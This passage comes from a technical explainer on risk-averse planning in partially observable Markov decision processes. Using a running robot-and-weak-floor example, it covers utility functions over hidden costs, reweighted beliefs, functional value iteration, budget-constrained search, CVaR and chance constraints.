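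For any fixed plan, the expected utility is an average of the expected utilities from each pair $(s,k)$, weighted by $\mu(s,k)$. It is therefore linear in $\mu$ even when $U$ is nonlinear, because $U$ affects only the values being averaged. The best achievable value is the minimum of these linear functions over all plans, so it is concave in $\mu$. Ordinary POMDPs have the same kind of structure in the belief, and their planners exploit it.

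For infinite runs with a discount factor below 1, Bäuerle and Rieder prove that the optimal value solves a fixed-point equation, whether $U$ is convex or concave. A single decision rule then serves for the whole run, but it takes $\beta^t$ as an input, so an agent with the same $\mu$ may act differently early and late in the run.

Their example is a house sale. Offers come from a distribution with an unknown parameter, and rejecting an offer has a hidden cost that depends on the same parameter. The best policy is to accept the first offer that reaches a reservation level, which the seller calculates from the joint distribution of the parameter and the cost so far. Two sellers with the same beliefs about the parameter can therefore have different reservation levels if their beliefs about the cost so far differ.

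A joint belief over the state and the cost so far can be much larger than an ordinary belief over the state alone. With 100 hidden states, 50 steps and whole-number costs from 0 to 20 per step, there are 1,001 possible totals, so the agent needs up to 100,100 probabilities instead of 100. Discounting makes this worse because different sequences of costs then rarely add up to the same total.

### When the agent knows what it has spent

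If costs don't depend on the hidden state, the agent can add them up from its own actions. For example, a robot can do this if its only cost is time and it knows how long each action takes. Bäuerle and Rieder show that $\mu$ then reduces to the ordinary belief plus one known number, the total cost so far. The robot in the opening paragraph, which switches from scanning to crossing at 15.4, needs to remember only the belief and this total.

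The same pair is enough if costs depend on the hidden state but the agent sees each one as it occurs. Laschos and colleagues describe this assumption as a common workaround. But a visible cost is also evidence about the state, so the agent must use it to update its belief. If the first robot could inspect its suspension, it would know whether the floor was weak. It would then take the detour if the suspension was bent and cross otherwise, and the certainty equivalent under the squared cost would fall from 4.12 to 3.07. A designer who wrongly assumes that costs are visible will therefore overrate the plan, which is one reason Hou and colleagues treat observed and unobserved costs as separate cases.

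### The reweighted belief under exponential utility

Exponential utility makes the problem much smaller even when costs are hidden. Let $C'$ be the remaining cost under some plan. Since $e^{\gamma(k+C')}=e^{\gamma k}e^{\gamma C'}$, the expected utility of the plan is

$$\sum_{s,k}\mu(s,k)\,e^{\gamma k}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\gamma C'}\mid s\big]=\sum_s\sigma(s)\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\gamma C'}\mid s\big],\qquad \sigma(s)=\sum_k e^{\gamma k}\mu(s,k)$$

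All the possible past costs in a state now collapse into a single weight $\sigma(s)$. Dividing every weight by their sum changes the value of all plans by the same factor, so it leaves their order alone and produces a distribution over hidden states:

$$\hat b(s)=\frac{\sigma(s)}{\sum_{s'}\sigma(s')}$$

A known past cost cancels out completely, but when the cost is hidden, only the part common to all states cancels. States associated with higher past costs gain weight.

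For the first robot at $\gamma=0.1$, the sound floor has a weight of $0.95\times e^{0}=0.95$ and the weak floor has a weight of $0.05\times e^{1}=0.136$. The reweighted belief in a weak floor is 0.136/1.086, or 12.5%. For the second robot, the possible damage multiplies both weights by 1.086, so the reweighted belief remains 5%.

The next table shows the effect on the plans. The second and third columns give $\mathbb{E}[e^{0.1C'}]$ for each state of the floor. The last two give the certainty equivalent of the remaining cost when the weak floor has a weight of 5% or 12.5%.

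| Plan | Sound floor | Weak floor | Certainty equivalent at 5% | Certainty equivalent at 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 1.105 | 7.389 | 3.50 | 6.37 |
| Scan, then follow the report | 1.248 | 2.159 | 2.58 | 3.09 |
| Detour | 1.350 | 1.350 | 3 | 3 |

Scanning is best for weights between about 2.7% and 11.1%, and the detour is best for higher weights. The second robot scans, and the first takes the detour. A planner that gave the first robot only the ordinary belief would wrongly make it scan.

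The agent doesn't have to store $\mu$ to find $\hat b$, because $\hat b$ has its own update:

$$\hat b'(s')\;\propto\;O(s',a,o)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,e^{\gamma\beta^t c(s,a)}\,\hat b(s)$$

This update differs from Bayes' rule only in the factor $e^{\gamma\beta^t c(s,a)}$, which gives more weight to states where the action has a higher cost. With discounting, the effective risk parameter $\gamma\beta^t$ shrinks at every step. If the cost does not depend on the hidden state, the factor cancels and the exponential planner's $\hat b$ is the ordinary belief.

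The value recursion needs a matching change. In place of the probability of each observation, it uses

$$\hat Q(o\mid \hat b,a)=\sum_{s,s'}e^{\gamma\beta^t c(s,a)}\,T(s,a,s')\,O(s',a,o)\,\hat b(s)$$

These numbers sum to the average of $e^{\gamma\beta^t c(s,a)}$ under $\hat b$, rather than to one. The cost of the current step enters the calculation through this sum, so a programmer who normalises the numbers out of habit removes that cost.

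Bäuerle and Rieder point out that $\hat b$ is the information state of James, Baras and Elliott. The older derivations use a "change of measure". They start from an imaginary reference model in which the observations are noise unrelated to the state, then correct for this by multiplying, for each observation, by the ratio of its real probability to its probability in the reference model. Bäuerle and Rieder obtain the same result directly from $\mu$, which makes its meaning clearer.

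Zhang, Chen and Huang (2024), in *Provably Efficient Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight Observation*, still use the reference model, for an agent that has to learn the probabilities and sees the hidden states only after each run. They keep the weights $\sigma$ without normalising them and call them the "risk belief". Their sum then records the past. For the first robot, it is 1.086, and $\ln(1.086)/0.1=0.82$ is the certainty equivalent of the possible damage alone. Adding the detour's 3 gives 3.82 for the whole run. The normalised version loses the 0.82, which has no effect on the choice but matters to anyone who wants the value of the whole run. (Zhang, Chen and Huang count rewards instead of costs, so in their paper a negative $\gamma$ means risk aversion.)

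### A decision weight, not a probability

The probability that the floor is weak is still 5%, because the robot has received no new evidence. Out of 1,000 robots in the first robot's position, about 50 would be facing a weak floor. The extra weight in the 12.5% reflects how much worse a further loss would be if the robot has already lost 10.

The reweighted belief also changes with $\gamma$, which an estimate of the floor's condition should not do. For the first robot, the reweighted probability of a weak floor is 8% at $\gamma=0.05$, 28% at $\gamma=0.2$ and 89% at $\gamma=0.5$. It also gives poor forecasts. The scan will report "weak" 14% of the time, but someone who used the reweighted figure of 12.5% as the probability of a weak floor would predict 20%. Anything the robot tells a maintenance crew, or that an engineer checks against records, should therefore come from the ordinary belief.

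Reweighting can also make the robot less careful about the floor. Suppose builders have just reinforced the beams and left debris in the passage, so the robot bends its suspension on the way to a *sound* floor but not a weak one. At $\gamma=0.1$, the weight of the weak floor then falls from 5% to 1.9%, and the robot crosses without scanning. Its total cost would be 11 on a sound floor and 20 on a weak one, compared with 1 and 20 for the original robot. Breaking through is now closer in total cost to the normal outcome, so a planner that evaluates total cost does less to prevent it. This is the wrong behaviour if the designer wants the robot to avoid breaking through whatever else has happened to it.

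The reweighted belief $\hat b$ can also be read as the part of the previous section's adversarial distortion that comes from costs already incurred. The adversary's probability of a weak floor remains at 12.5% if the first robot takes the detour, since the detour costs the same in both states, but rises further, to 49%, if the robot crosses.

### Other utility functions with a short memory

Squared cost requires more memory than the exponential, which needs one number per state, but less than the general case, which needs a whole distribution of costs per state. Expanding the square gives $(k+C')^2=k^2+2kC'+C'^2$, and the first term is the same for every plan. The agent therefore needs only the belief $b(s)$ and, for each state, the sum $m(s)=\sum_k k\,\mu(s,k)$. For the first robot, $m$ is 0 for the sound floor and 0.5 for the weak one. For the second robot, the values are 0.475 and 0.025,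 and this is the only difference between the two robots that is relevant to planning. By the same expansion, a whole-number power $p$ needs $p$ numbers per state.

For power functions in general, Bäuerle and Rieder simplify the problem only slightly. The agent still needs the joint distribution but no longer needs the current discount factor. Since a power function ranks plans the same way in any units, the agent can express its past costs in the units of the current step. At each step, it adds the new cost and divides the total by $\beta$.

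Laschos and colleagues handle weighted sums of exponentials, $U(C)=\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{sign}(\lambda_i)\,e^{\lambda_i C}$, by keeping one reweighted belief for each exponential, because each $\lambda_i$ reweights the states differently. Each exponential also has its own common factors, which no longer cancel, so the agent must keep a running total for each. With 100 states and two exponentials, this comes to about 200 numbers instead of the 100,100 in the earlier example. The method is less general than Bäuerle and Rieder's, since it applies only to a class of problems with finite runs, states and noise, and it loses its advantage if the utility function needs many exponentials.

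This method applies more widely than the formula suggests, because the exponentials only have to approximate the designer's utility function over the range of totals that can occur. If the approximation is never off by more than $\varepsilon$ in that range, the best plan under the approximation has an expected utility within $2\varepsilon$ of the best achievable under the designer's function.

The linear-plus-exponential function $C+0.1e^{0.2C}$ is similar. The agent needs the ordinary belief for the linear part and the weights $\sigma$ at $\gamma=0.2$ for the exponential part. It must leave these weights unnormalised, because their size relative to the linear part now matters. With this function, the second robot crosses, as it would with no past costs, but the first scans.

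### What goes wrong if the planner averages the hidden cost

It is tempting to avoid all this by replacing each unknown cost with its average under the belief and treating the result as money spent. The agent would then need only the belief and one number. The algorithm that Marecki and Varakantham published in 2010 contains this step. They work with rewards and wealth $w$, and their Bellman equation, the rule that computes values backwards from the last step, has the form

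$$V_{n+1}(b,w)=\max_a\sum_o\Pr(o\mid a,b)\,V_n\Big(b',\;w+\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)\Big)$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the reward. The sum inside $V_n$ is the average reward over the hidden states, so the utility function never sees the individual outcomes.

Crossing the floor, where the cost depends on which of two hidden states is true, shows how much this can matter. In terms of costs, the equation adds 1.95 to the total in every case, although the true cost is either 1 or 20. With the squared cost, crossing gets an expected utility of 1.95², or 3.80, when the correct value is 20.95. The detour costs 3, and under the same averaging the scanning plan costs 2.11 or 4, depending on the report. Crossing therefore appears to cost less than any possible outcome of the other plans, so the planner chooses it for every increasing utility function. Raising $\gamma$ never makes the robot scan or take the detour,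 even though the detour is the correct choice when $\gamma$ is above 0.174.

The 2010 paper does this correctly elsewhere, in its values for fixed policies and in Lemma 3, where each state's own reward is added to the wealth. For the crossing, that gives 20.95. The two calculations agree if the reward doesn't depend on the hidden state or if the utility function is linear. Otherwise they describe different objectives, and a programmer who implements the Bellman equation as printed will get a planner that ignores part of the risk.

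Laschos and colleagues cite the paper as a case in which the agent observes its running cost. The equation is still wrong under that reading, because an agent that sees its costs would add 1 or 20 to the total and update its belief at the same time.

Averaging can only remove risk in a single step, but over several steps it can also add risk that isn't there. Suppose a job costs 1 in either the first step or the second, with equal probability, and the agent learns which only after the first step. The total is always 1. An averaging planner records 0.5 for the first step and then adds 0 or 1 for the second, so it treats the total as equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. With the squared cost, it would accept a certain cost of up to 1.12 to avoid a job that always costs 1.

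The same averaging is common in current work on planners that use the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) defines the total cost of a run as a sum of costs averaged over the belief, and *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) defines the cost of a single action as the same kind of average. With a total defined this way, crossing the floor has a certain cost of 1.95, so its CVaR is 1.95 at every $\alpha$, while the CVaR of the real cost at $\alpha=0.05$ is 20. This definition is deliberate, whereas the averaging in the 2010 equation is an inconsistency. It captures the risk that later observations will raise the expected cost, but not the risk that the agent is already in a bad state.

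In *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, Pariente and Indelman (2026) identify this gap in existing methods. They replace the average cost of each step with its CVaR over the belief and add up the expected values of these as usual. At $\alpha=0.05$, crossing then has a cost of 20 and the robot takes the detour. The designer can keep any existing risk-neutral planner and change only how it computes costs, and the agent again has to remember only the ordinary belief. However, the planner evaluates each step separately. A hidden past loss of 10 doesn't affect the next decision, so the two robots with the bent suspensions would always get the same plan.

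## How are risk-sensitive plans computed, and for how large a problem?

Exact methods for risk-sensitive POMDPs can handle up to a few hundred hidden states, and only if runs are short. The recursion over the joint distribution $\mu$ defines the best plan, but $\mu$ can take infinitely many values, so a planner can't store an answer for each one. Functional value iteration instead computes each plan's value for all $\mu$ at once, in a compact form. Depth-first search evaluates only the distributions the agent can reach from its starting point.

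### Functional value iteration

An ordinary POMDP planner represents each plan as a vector of its expected costs, one for each possible hidden state. For crossing the floor, the expected cost is 1 if the floor is sound and 20 if it is weak. A plan's expected cost at any belief is the average of these numbers, weighted by the belief, so the vectors are enough to compare all plans at all beliefs.

With a curved utility function, the value of a plan also depends on the cost so far, $k$. Functional value iteration therefore replaces each number with a function of $k$:

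$$\alpha(s)(k)=\mathbb{E}\big[U(k+C')\mid s\big]$$

This is the expected utility of the whole run if the true state is $s$, the agent has already spent $k$ and the plan adds a further cost $C'$. Liu and Koenig devised the method in 2006 for agents that see the state, and Marecki and Varakantham extended it to hidden states in 2010. Without discounting, it works backwards from the end of the run:

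1. With no steps left, the total is final, so every entry is $U$ itself.
2. To add a step, the planner picks an action $a$ and, for each possible observation $o$, one of the plans $v(o)$ that it already has for the remaining steps. The new plan has the entries

$$\alpha_{a,v}(s)(k)=\sum_{s',o}T(s,a,s')\,O(s',a,o)\,\alpha_{v(o)}(s')\big(k+c(s,a)\big)$$

3. The planner does this for every combination of action and follow-up plans, and then discards the plans that are never best.

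In the floor example, the robot can cross or detour at once, or scan and then do either after each of the two reports. That makes six plans, of which three survive:

| Plan | Floor sound | Floor weak |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | $U(k+1)$ | $U(k+20)$ |
| Detour | $U(k+3)$ | $U(k+3)$ |
| Scan, then follow the report | $0.9\,U(k+2)+0.1\,U(k+4)$ | $0.9\,U(k+4)+0.1\,U(k+21)$ |

The planner can discard the other three for any increasing utility function. Scanning and then ignoring the report always costs 1 more than making the same choice without a scan, and in both states, acting against the report is worse than following it.

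If $U$ is piecewise-linear, every entry is too, because the second step only shifts functions sideways and averages them. For example, the function $C+2\max(0,C-5)$ triples the weight of each unit beyond a total of 5. One calculation covers every past cost. With this function, a robot that knows its past cost and believes that the floor is weak with probability 0.05 should scan if that cost is below about 3.3 and cross if it is above.

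The difficulty is the number of plans. With $N$ plans for the remaining steps, the next round produces $N^{|\Omega|}$ plans for each action. With two actions and two observations, there are 2 plans for one step, 8 for two, 128 for three, 32,768 for four and more than two billion for five. Each round also adds bends to the functions. The method is therefore practical only if the planner can discard most plans early.

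A plan is worth keeping if it is best for at least one combination of belief $b$ and past cost $k$. Over a range of $k$ in which the plan's value in each state $s$ is a straight line, $p_s+q_sk$, its value at belief $b$ is $\sum_s b(s)(p_s+q_sk)$. Marecki and Varakantham call such functions bilinear because they are linear in the belief for a fixed $k$ and linear in $k$ for a fixed belief. Plans are normally tested with a linear program, but a linear program cannot contain the products $b(s)k$, so the 2010 algorithm uses a linear relaxation of the test. A common relaxation replaces each product with a separate variable $z_s$ that may lie anywhere between $k_1b(s)$ and $k_2b(s)$, where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the ends of the range.

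This relaxation never discards a useful plan, but it may keep useless ones because it effectively lets the past cost differ from state to state. When costs are hidden, the past cost can actually differ this way, as with the robot whose suspension is bent only if the floor is weak, so some of the seemingly useless plans are worth keeping.

The algorithm's Bellman equation, as printed in 2010, wrongly averages hidden costs. The later version by Hou and colleagues avoids this error because it shifts each state's function by that state's own cost, as in the formula above.

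With exponential utility, the planner needs only one number per state instead of a function, because $\alpha(s)(k)=e^{\gamma k}\alpha(s)(0)$. The update multiplies by $e^{\gamma c(s,a)}$ where a risk-neutral planner adds $c(s,a)$. A programmer can adapt an existing POMDP solver by changing the update and replacing the ordinary belief with the reweighted one, and each round then takes about as long as before. With discounting, the planner also needs a separate set of vectors for each time step. Large total costs can cause overflow. Double precision can't store $e^x$ for $x$ above about 709, so at $\gamma=0.1$ a total cost of 7,100 is too large, and the program has to work with logarithms or rescale the vectors.

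### Depth-first search within a budget

Functional value iteration computes a plan for every belief, including beliefs that the agent will never hold. Hou and colleagues avoid this work for the budget objective, in which the agent tries to reach a goal before its total cost exceeds a limit. They assume that every action has a positive cost, and that the agent can tell when it has reached a goal state and when the budget has run out, even if it can't observe individual costs.

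The belief in this method is a distribution over pairs of hidden state and remaining budget, which is another form of the joint distribution $\mu$. Starting from the initial belief, the search tries each action and computes the probability of each resulting pair. Pairs in which the agent has reached the goal within budget count as successes, and pairs with a negative budget count as failures. For each possible observation, the search forms a new belief from the remaining pairs, calls itself on that belief and multiplies the result by the probability of reaching it. It records the action with the highest total probability of success. It can ignore randomized policies because at least one optimal policy is deterministic.

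The search always ends because every action uses up some of the budget. If actions cost at least 1 and the budget is 20, no run can last more than 20 steps. A smooth convex utility function has no such cut-off because further costs matter however much the agent has already spent. The budget objective ignores the size of an overshoot, which keeps the search manageable but also makes the objective a poor description of safety for the robot.

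On the floor with a budget of 2, crossing succeeds with probability 0.95 and the detour never succeeds. A scan leaves a budget of 1, so the robot can then succeed only by crossing, whatever the scan's result. Scanning first therefore also succeeds with probability 0.95, and the search finds a tie between it and crossing at once. The published pseudocode replaces its current choice only if another action is strictly better, so whether the robot makes the useless scan depends on the order in which the programmer lists the actions.

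Hou and colleagues compared the search with functional value iteration on randomly generated problems, using 50 problems for each setting and a limit of ten minutes per problem. Each problem had 2 actions per state, costs between 1 and 10, one starting state and one goal. The budget was a multiple of the cost of the shortest deterministic path to the goal. They also tried a point-based version of value iteration, which keeps only the best plan for each belief in a fixed sample, so the number of plans cannot exceed the size of the sample. The table gives the results for 100 states and hidden costs.

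| Budget as a multiple of the shortest path | Depth-first search: solved | Depth-first search: average time | Pruned value iteration: solved | Point-based version with 100 beliefs: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 100% | 0.2 s | 16% | 0.03 s |
| 1.50 | 100% | 3.9 s | 10% | 0.1 s |
| 1.75 | 98% | 35 s | 10% | 0.6 s |
| 2.00 | 86% | 132 s | 4% | 4.1 s |

The averages count each failure as ten minutes, so the eight problems that pruned value iteration solved at the tightest budget must have taken about four seconds each. The algorithm therefore either finished quickly or failed as the number of plans grew.

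The length of the run affects how long the depth-first search takes far more than the number of states does. Raising the budget from 1.25 to 2 times the shortest path made the average time almost 600 times as long. At that rate, a computer ten times as fast would extend the feasible budget by only about 0.25 times the shortest path. Raising the number of states from 50 to 400, with the budget at 1.5 times the shortest path, made the average time only 34 times as long, and the search still solved 92% of the largest problems.

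On these problems, the point-based version with 100 beliefs produced plans with an average success probability of 0.160 at the tightest budget, the same as the exact search. At the next budget it averaged 0.204, and the exact search averaged 0.205. At the loosest budget its average was higher, 0.247 against 0.214, but only because the exact search scored zero on every problem it failed to finish.

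### The price and value of observing costs

In three settings, the exact search solved every random problem, both with hidden and with visible costs. In those settings, observing costs raised the average probability of success from 0.160 to 0.163, from 0.205 to 0.214 and from 0.208 to 0.212, but the computation took 2 to 2.7 times as long.

These gains are small because the random problems, unlike the bent-suspension example, had no particular link between costs and the facts the agent needed to know. Planning takes more computing because a plan now needs a follow-up for every pair of cost and observation. With 2 observations and 10 possible costs, value iteration has to consider up to $N^{20}$ combinations of follow-ups per action instead of $N^2$.

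Hou and colleagues also used ten navigation problems from a 2011 planning competition, with new random costs, and ten taxi problems generated from real data. The taxi driver works in ten zones and chooses between moving to another zone and looking for passengers. In each half hour, the chance of finding passengers is either 0.75 or 0.25, and the driver can tell which with 80% accuracy.

With hidden costs, the depth-first search solved eight of the navigation problems and five of the taxi problems within ten minutes. Pruned value iteration solved three navigation problems and no taxi problems. The point-based version did badly here, although it had been very successful on the random problems. On the navigation problems, its plans had an average success probability of 0.045 with 1,000 beliefs and 0.006 with 100, compared with 0.057 for the exact depth-first search. On the taxi problems, its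 plans had no chance of success unless it used 1,000 beliefs, when they averaged 0.189, compared with 0.317 for the exact search.

Letting the agent observe costs made the point-based plans worse. With 1,000 beliefs, the average fell from 0.045 to 0.014 on the navigation problems and from 0.189 to 0.041 on the taxi problems. More information can't make the best plan worse, so the drop comes from the approximation. This is probably because the agent can now reach many more beliefs, so the same sample covers a smaller share of them. The planner returned some of its worthless plans in under a second, so its speed doesn't indicate whether a plan is good.

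### How hard the problem is in theory

Hou and colleagues prove that the budget problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with input size. No known algorithm solves all such problems quickly.

Most of the difficulty, however, exists even without risk aversion. Preuett, Zhang and Ahmad (2026) note in *Provable Distributional Value Iteration under Partial Observability* that risk-neutral POMDPs with a limited number of steps are already PSPACE-complete. Without a limit they are undecidable even with discounting, which means that no algorithm can solve every case. Dropping the utility function would therefore still leave a problem that is intractable in the worst case. The utility function adds the need to keep track of past costs, and exponential utility keeps that addition small.

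Negative costs make the budget problem undecidable too. An electric car that regains charge on a downhill road can exceed a limit on net energy use and later drop back below it, so the search can no longer abandon a run as soon as the budget is negative. The budget also no longer limits the number of steps. The designer can make the problem finite again by setting a maximum number of steps, but the search then ignores longer plans.

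### Learning the model and tracking whole distributions

All of these methods need the true probabilities. The agent that Zhang and colleagues studied in 2024 has to learn them while it minimises entropic risk, and it sees the hidden states only after each run. In the robot example, an engineer would have to inspect the beams after every run, including runs where the robot took the detour. Otherwise a robot that always detours would never learn how often floors are weak. Zhang and colleagues mention robots trained in simulation and data centre scheduling as settings where seeing the hidden states afterwards is realistic.

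Their algorithm estimates the probabilities from the revealed states and plans as if rarely tried actions were somewhat better than the data suggest, which encourages exploration. The main result is a bound on regret, the total amount by which the agent falls short of the best policy while it learns. The bound contains the factor

$$\frac{e^{|\gamma|H}-1}{|\gamma|H}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. The factor is 1.7 if $|\gamma|H$ is 1, about 29 if it is 5, and about 2,200 if it is 10. The number of runs that guarantees a given accuracy grows with its square, so strong risk aversion can make the guarantee worthless in practice.

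The evidence here is a theorem about learning. Planning still takes a lot of computation because the algorithm computes a value for every possible history of actions and observations. With 2 actions, 2 observations and 10 steps, there are about a million complete histories.

Preuett and colleagues also allow for hidden states. For each state, their method, distributional point-based value iteration, stores a whole probability distribution of future rewards instead of just an average, as an ordinary planner does. It still chooses actions by their expected reward and doesn't yet optimise a risk-averse objective. In principle, these distributions hold more information than functional value iteration needs, because the distribution of the remaining cost $C'$ in each state is enough to calculate $\mathbb{E}[U(k+C')\mid s]$ for any utility function $U$ and any past cost $k$.

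But a risk-averse version would have to use $U$ when it decides which plans to keep. At the robot's belief of 5%, a planner that compares averages keeps crossing and discards the scan and the detour. Applying a convex function to the distribution for crossing afterwards will show that the plan is bad, but the better plans will already be gone.

The tests used only two hidden states, a sensor that is right 60% of the time and a sample of 20 beliefs. The method found the same risk-neutral solution as ordinary point-based value iteration, in the same number of rounds, but with a fixed reward in each state it took 9.59 seconds instead of 0.077. With random rewards it took 214 seconds instead of 0.075, almost 2,900 times as long, because every update combines 51 possible totals with 40 possible rewards.

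*Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) also uses entropic utility with hidden states, but for teams whose members each have their own observations. Its agents are risk-seeking, so the method has a purpose other than safety.

### Tree search and the problem of rare accidents

Monte Carlo tree search plans by simulating many runs from the present state and gradually concentrating on the actions with the best results. Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*, adapt it to entropic risk for agents that see the state. For each action, the planner keeps the simulated costs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ from that point on and estimates

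$$\hat\rho=\frac1\gamma\ln\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\gamma x_i}\Big)$$

The planner next tries the action with the lowest estimate after subtracting a bonus proportional to $N^{1/4}/\sqrt n$, where $N$ is the number of visits to that point in the tree and $n$ is the number of times the action has been tried there. Actions with few trials get a large bonus, so a few bad outcomes don't rule them out. With discounting, the planner uses a smaller risk parameter for later steps, as the exponential recursion requires.

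Santos and colleagues prove that the estimate at the root of the tree converges to the lowest achievable entropic risk. If costs lie between $-R$ and $R$, their error bound for a single decision after $n$ simulations is proportional to $e^{2\gamma R}/\sqrt n$. The floor's total costs range from 1 to 21, and subtracting 11 from all of them gives $R=10$ without changing any decisions. Doubling $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.2 then makes the bound 7.4 times as large, and returning it to its earlier value takes about 55 times as many simulations.

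The floor example also shows why risk-averse planning needs so many samples. At $\gamma=0.2$, the scanning plan has a certainty equivalent of 3.26, so the detour, at 3, is better. But the robot breaks through in only 0.5% of scanning runs, and 100 simulated runs have a 61% chance of containing no accident. If they contain none, the estimate for scanning is about 2.33 and the planner wrongly prefers the scan. If exactly one run contains an accident, the estimate is about 4.05.

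The experiments covered a four-state problem with 20 steps, a 5 × 3 grid with a pitfall and 15 steps, and a robot that packs groceries into bags for 5 steps. The researchers could compute the exact optimum for the first two, and the search came close to it in 18 of 19 settings. The packing problem has about 20 billion states, too many for an exact solution. There, the robot crushed or spilled something 40 times in 500 runs at a risk parameter of 1, and 7 times at a risk parameter of 25. Total costs in these tests lie between 0 and 1, so a risk parameter of 25 corresponds to $\gamma=1.2$ for a task with a worst total cost of 21.

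Santos and colleagues adapted an alternative from 2023 work by Hayes and others, and it did about as well, with 40 and 5 accidents. It adds the accumulated cost to the state and applies the utility function once, at the end of each simulated run, so it works with any utility function, unlike the entropic search.

*Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital and colleagues, 2026) extends the entropic search to goals that depend on how often the agent visits each state. The introductory example is a robot that should explore three rooms evenly but may suffer irreparable damage on the way to one of them. A sufficiently risk-averse robot visits only the other two. Here too the agent sees the state, but it has to remember how often it has visited each state.

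Neither of these searches handles hidden states, but the method that applies the utility function at the end extends to them naturally. The planner would draw a hidden state from the belief, simulate a run with the costs that this state implies, apply $U$ to the total, and group the runs by what the agent would have observed. It would have to track the past cost of each drawn state separately. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* already adapts three standard tree planners for hidden states to another risk criterion, CVaR. With a convex utility function, rare accidents would again be the main obstacle, because the planner needs enough simulated runs to include them wherever they could change its choice.

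## How does a utility function differ from a hard constraint?

A constraint sets a limit on harm, and the planner looks for the lowest-cost plan within it. A utility function instead fixes how much extra cost the agent will accept to avoid a given risk, so it can rank any two plans but never rules one out. The word "hard" can mislead, because most hard constraints for POMDPs strictly limit only an average or a probability. A robot can satisfy such a constraint and still come to harm, for example by falling through a floor.

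### What the limit applies to

In a constrained POMDP, the planner minimises one expected total while it keeps another below a limit:

$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[C]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[D]\le d$$

Here $D$ might be energy use, damage to the wheels or time spent in a restricted area. A chance-constrained POMDP instead limits the probability of a specified bad event:

$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[C]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr(\text{failure at any step})\le\Delta$$

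Khonji, Jasour and Williams, in *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP*, define failure as entering any of a set of risky states, after which the agent can no longer act. They prove that any chance-constrained problem can be converted into an ordinary constrained one. If $D$ is 1 on runs with a failure and 0 on all others, its average is the probability of failure.

The effect of a constraint depends on the choice of $D$. Suppose $D$ is the cost of repairs and its average may not exceed 1. Crossing the floor in the running example meets this limit, because a 5% chance of a repair costing 19 averages 0.95. The robot may also cross the floor that has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being weak and costs 1,901 to break through, because its average is also 0.95. A 1% chance constraint forbids crossing the first floor but allows crossing the second, where the loss is 100 times as large.

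Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, explain why planners usually allow a small probability of failure. There is nearly always some chance that a gust of wind will push an aircraft off course, so often no plan has zero risk. Their planner lets the passenger of a small automated aircraft set separate limits on different risks. In their example, the chance of missing a scheduled stop must stay below 1%, and the chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone must stay below 0.0001%.

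A few formulations do impose a requirement on every possible run. *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs*, by Chatterjee, Novotný and colleagues, illustrates this with a robot that mines ore of one of two types. The ore is of the first type with probability 0.9. Each type has its own fast mining method, which fails catastrophically on the other type. The robot can also use a safe method, which works 60% of the time and otherwise changes nothing, or a sensor, which identifies the type but takes one step. The reward for mining the ore is 100, halved for each step taken beforehand.

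Guessing the more likely type has the highest expected payoff, 45, but it may earn nothing. Using the sensor first always earns 25. If every run must earn at least 5, the best plan is to try the safe method twice and then use the sensor. This plan earns 37 on average and 6.25 at worst. The robot's belief is the same after one failed attempt as after two, but its next action is different. It must therefore also remember how far it is from the required payoff.

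A guarantee of this kind depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are. Like the infinitely bad utility described earlier, a strict limit of 10 on the total cost would force the robot to take the detour even if the floor had only a one-in-a-billion chance of being weak.

### Execution risk and the RAO\* algorithm

To enforce a chance constraint, a planner needs to know how much risk each partial plan carries. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO\**, derive this quantity for POMDPs and call it the execution risk: the probability that the agent fails now or at any later step. If $r(b)$ is the probability that the agent is already in a failure state, then

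$$\mathrm{er}(b)=r(b)+\big(1-r(b)\big)\sum_o\Pr(o\mid\tilde b,a)\,\mathrm{er}(\tilde b'_o)$$

where $\tilde b$ is the belief with the failure states removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled, and $\tilde b'_o$ is the belief that follows from it after action $a$ and observation $o$. The removal prevents the planner from counting the same failed run twice. *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path* (2023) has the corresponding recursion for agents that see the state. In both settings the chance constraint is simply $\mathrm{er}(b_0)\le\Delta$ at the initial belief $b_0$.

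For the scanning plan, all the risk comes from the 0.58% chance of an accident after a report of "sound", so the execution risk is 0.86 × 0.0058, or 0.5%.

RAO\* searches forward through the beliefs that the agent can reach. It uses an optimistic estimate of performance to decide which plans to examine first, and an optimistic estimate $h$ of the execution risk to discard plans that are bound to break the limit. Rearranging the recursion gives the most risk that the plan can take after observation $o$:

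$$\mathrm{er}(\tilde b'_o)\le\frac{1}{\Pr(o)}\left(\frac{\Delta-r(b)}{1-r(b)}-\sum_{o'\neq o}\Pr(o')\,h(\tilde b'_{o'})\right)$$

With a 1% limit and $h=0$, the robot may take a risk of up to 0.01/0.14, or 7.1%, after a report of "weak". Crossing then has a 32% risk, so the planner discards it. After a report of "sound", the allowed risk is 1.16%, and the planner keeps crossing as an option. With a 0.1% limit, the allowed risk after "sound" falls to 0.116%, which rules out crossing there too. Scanning is then pointless, so the robot takes the detour at once.

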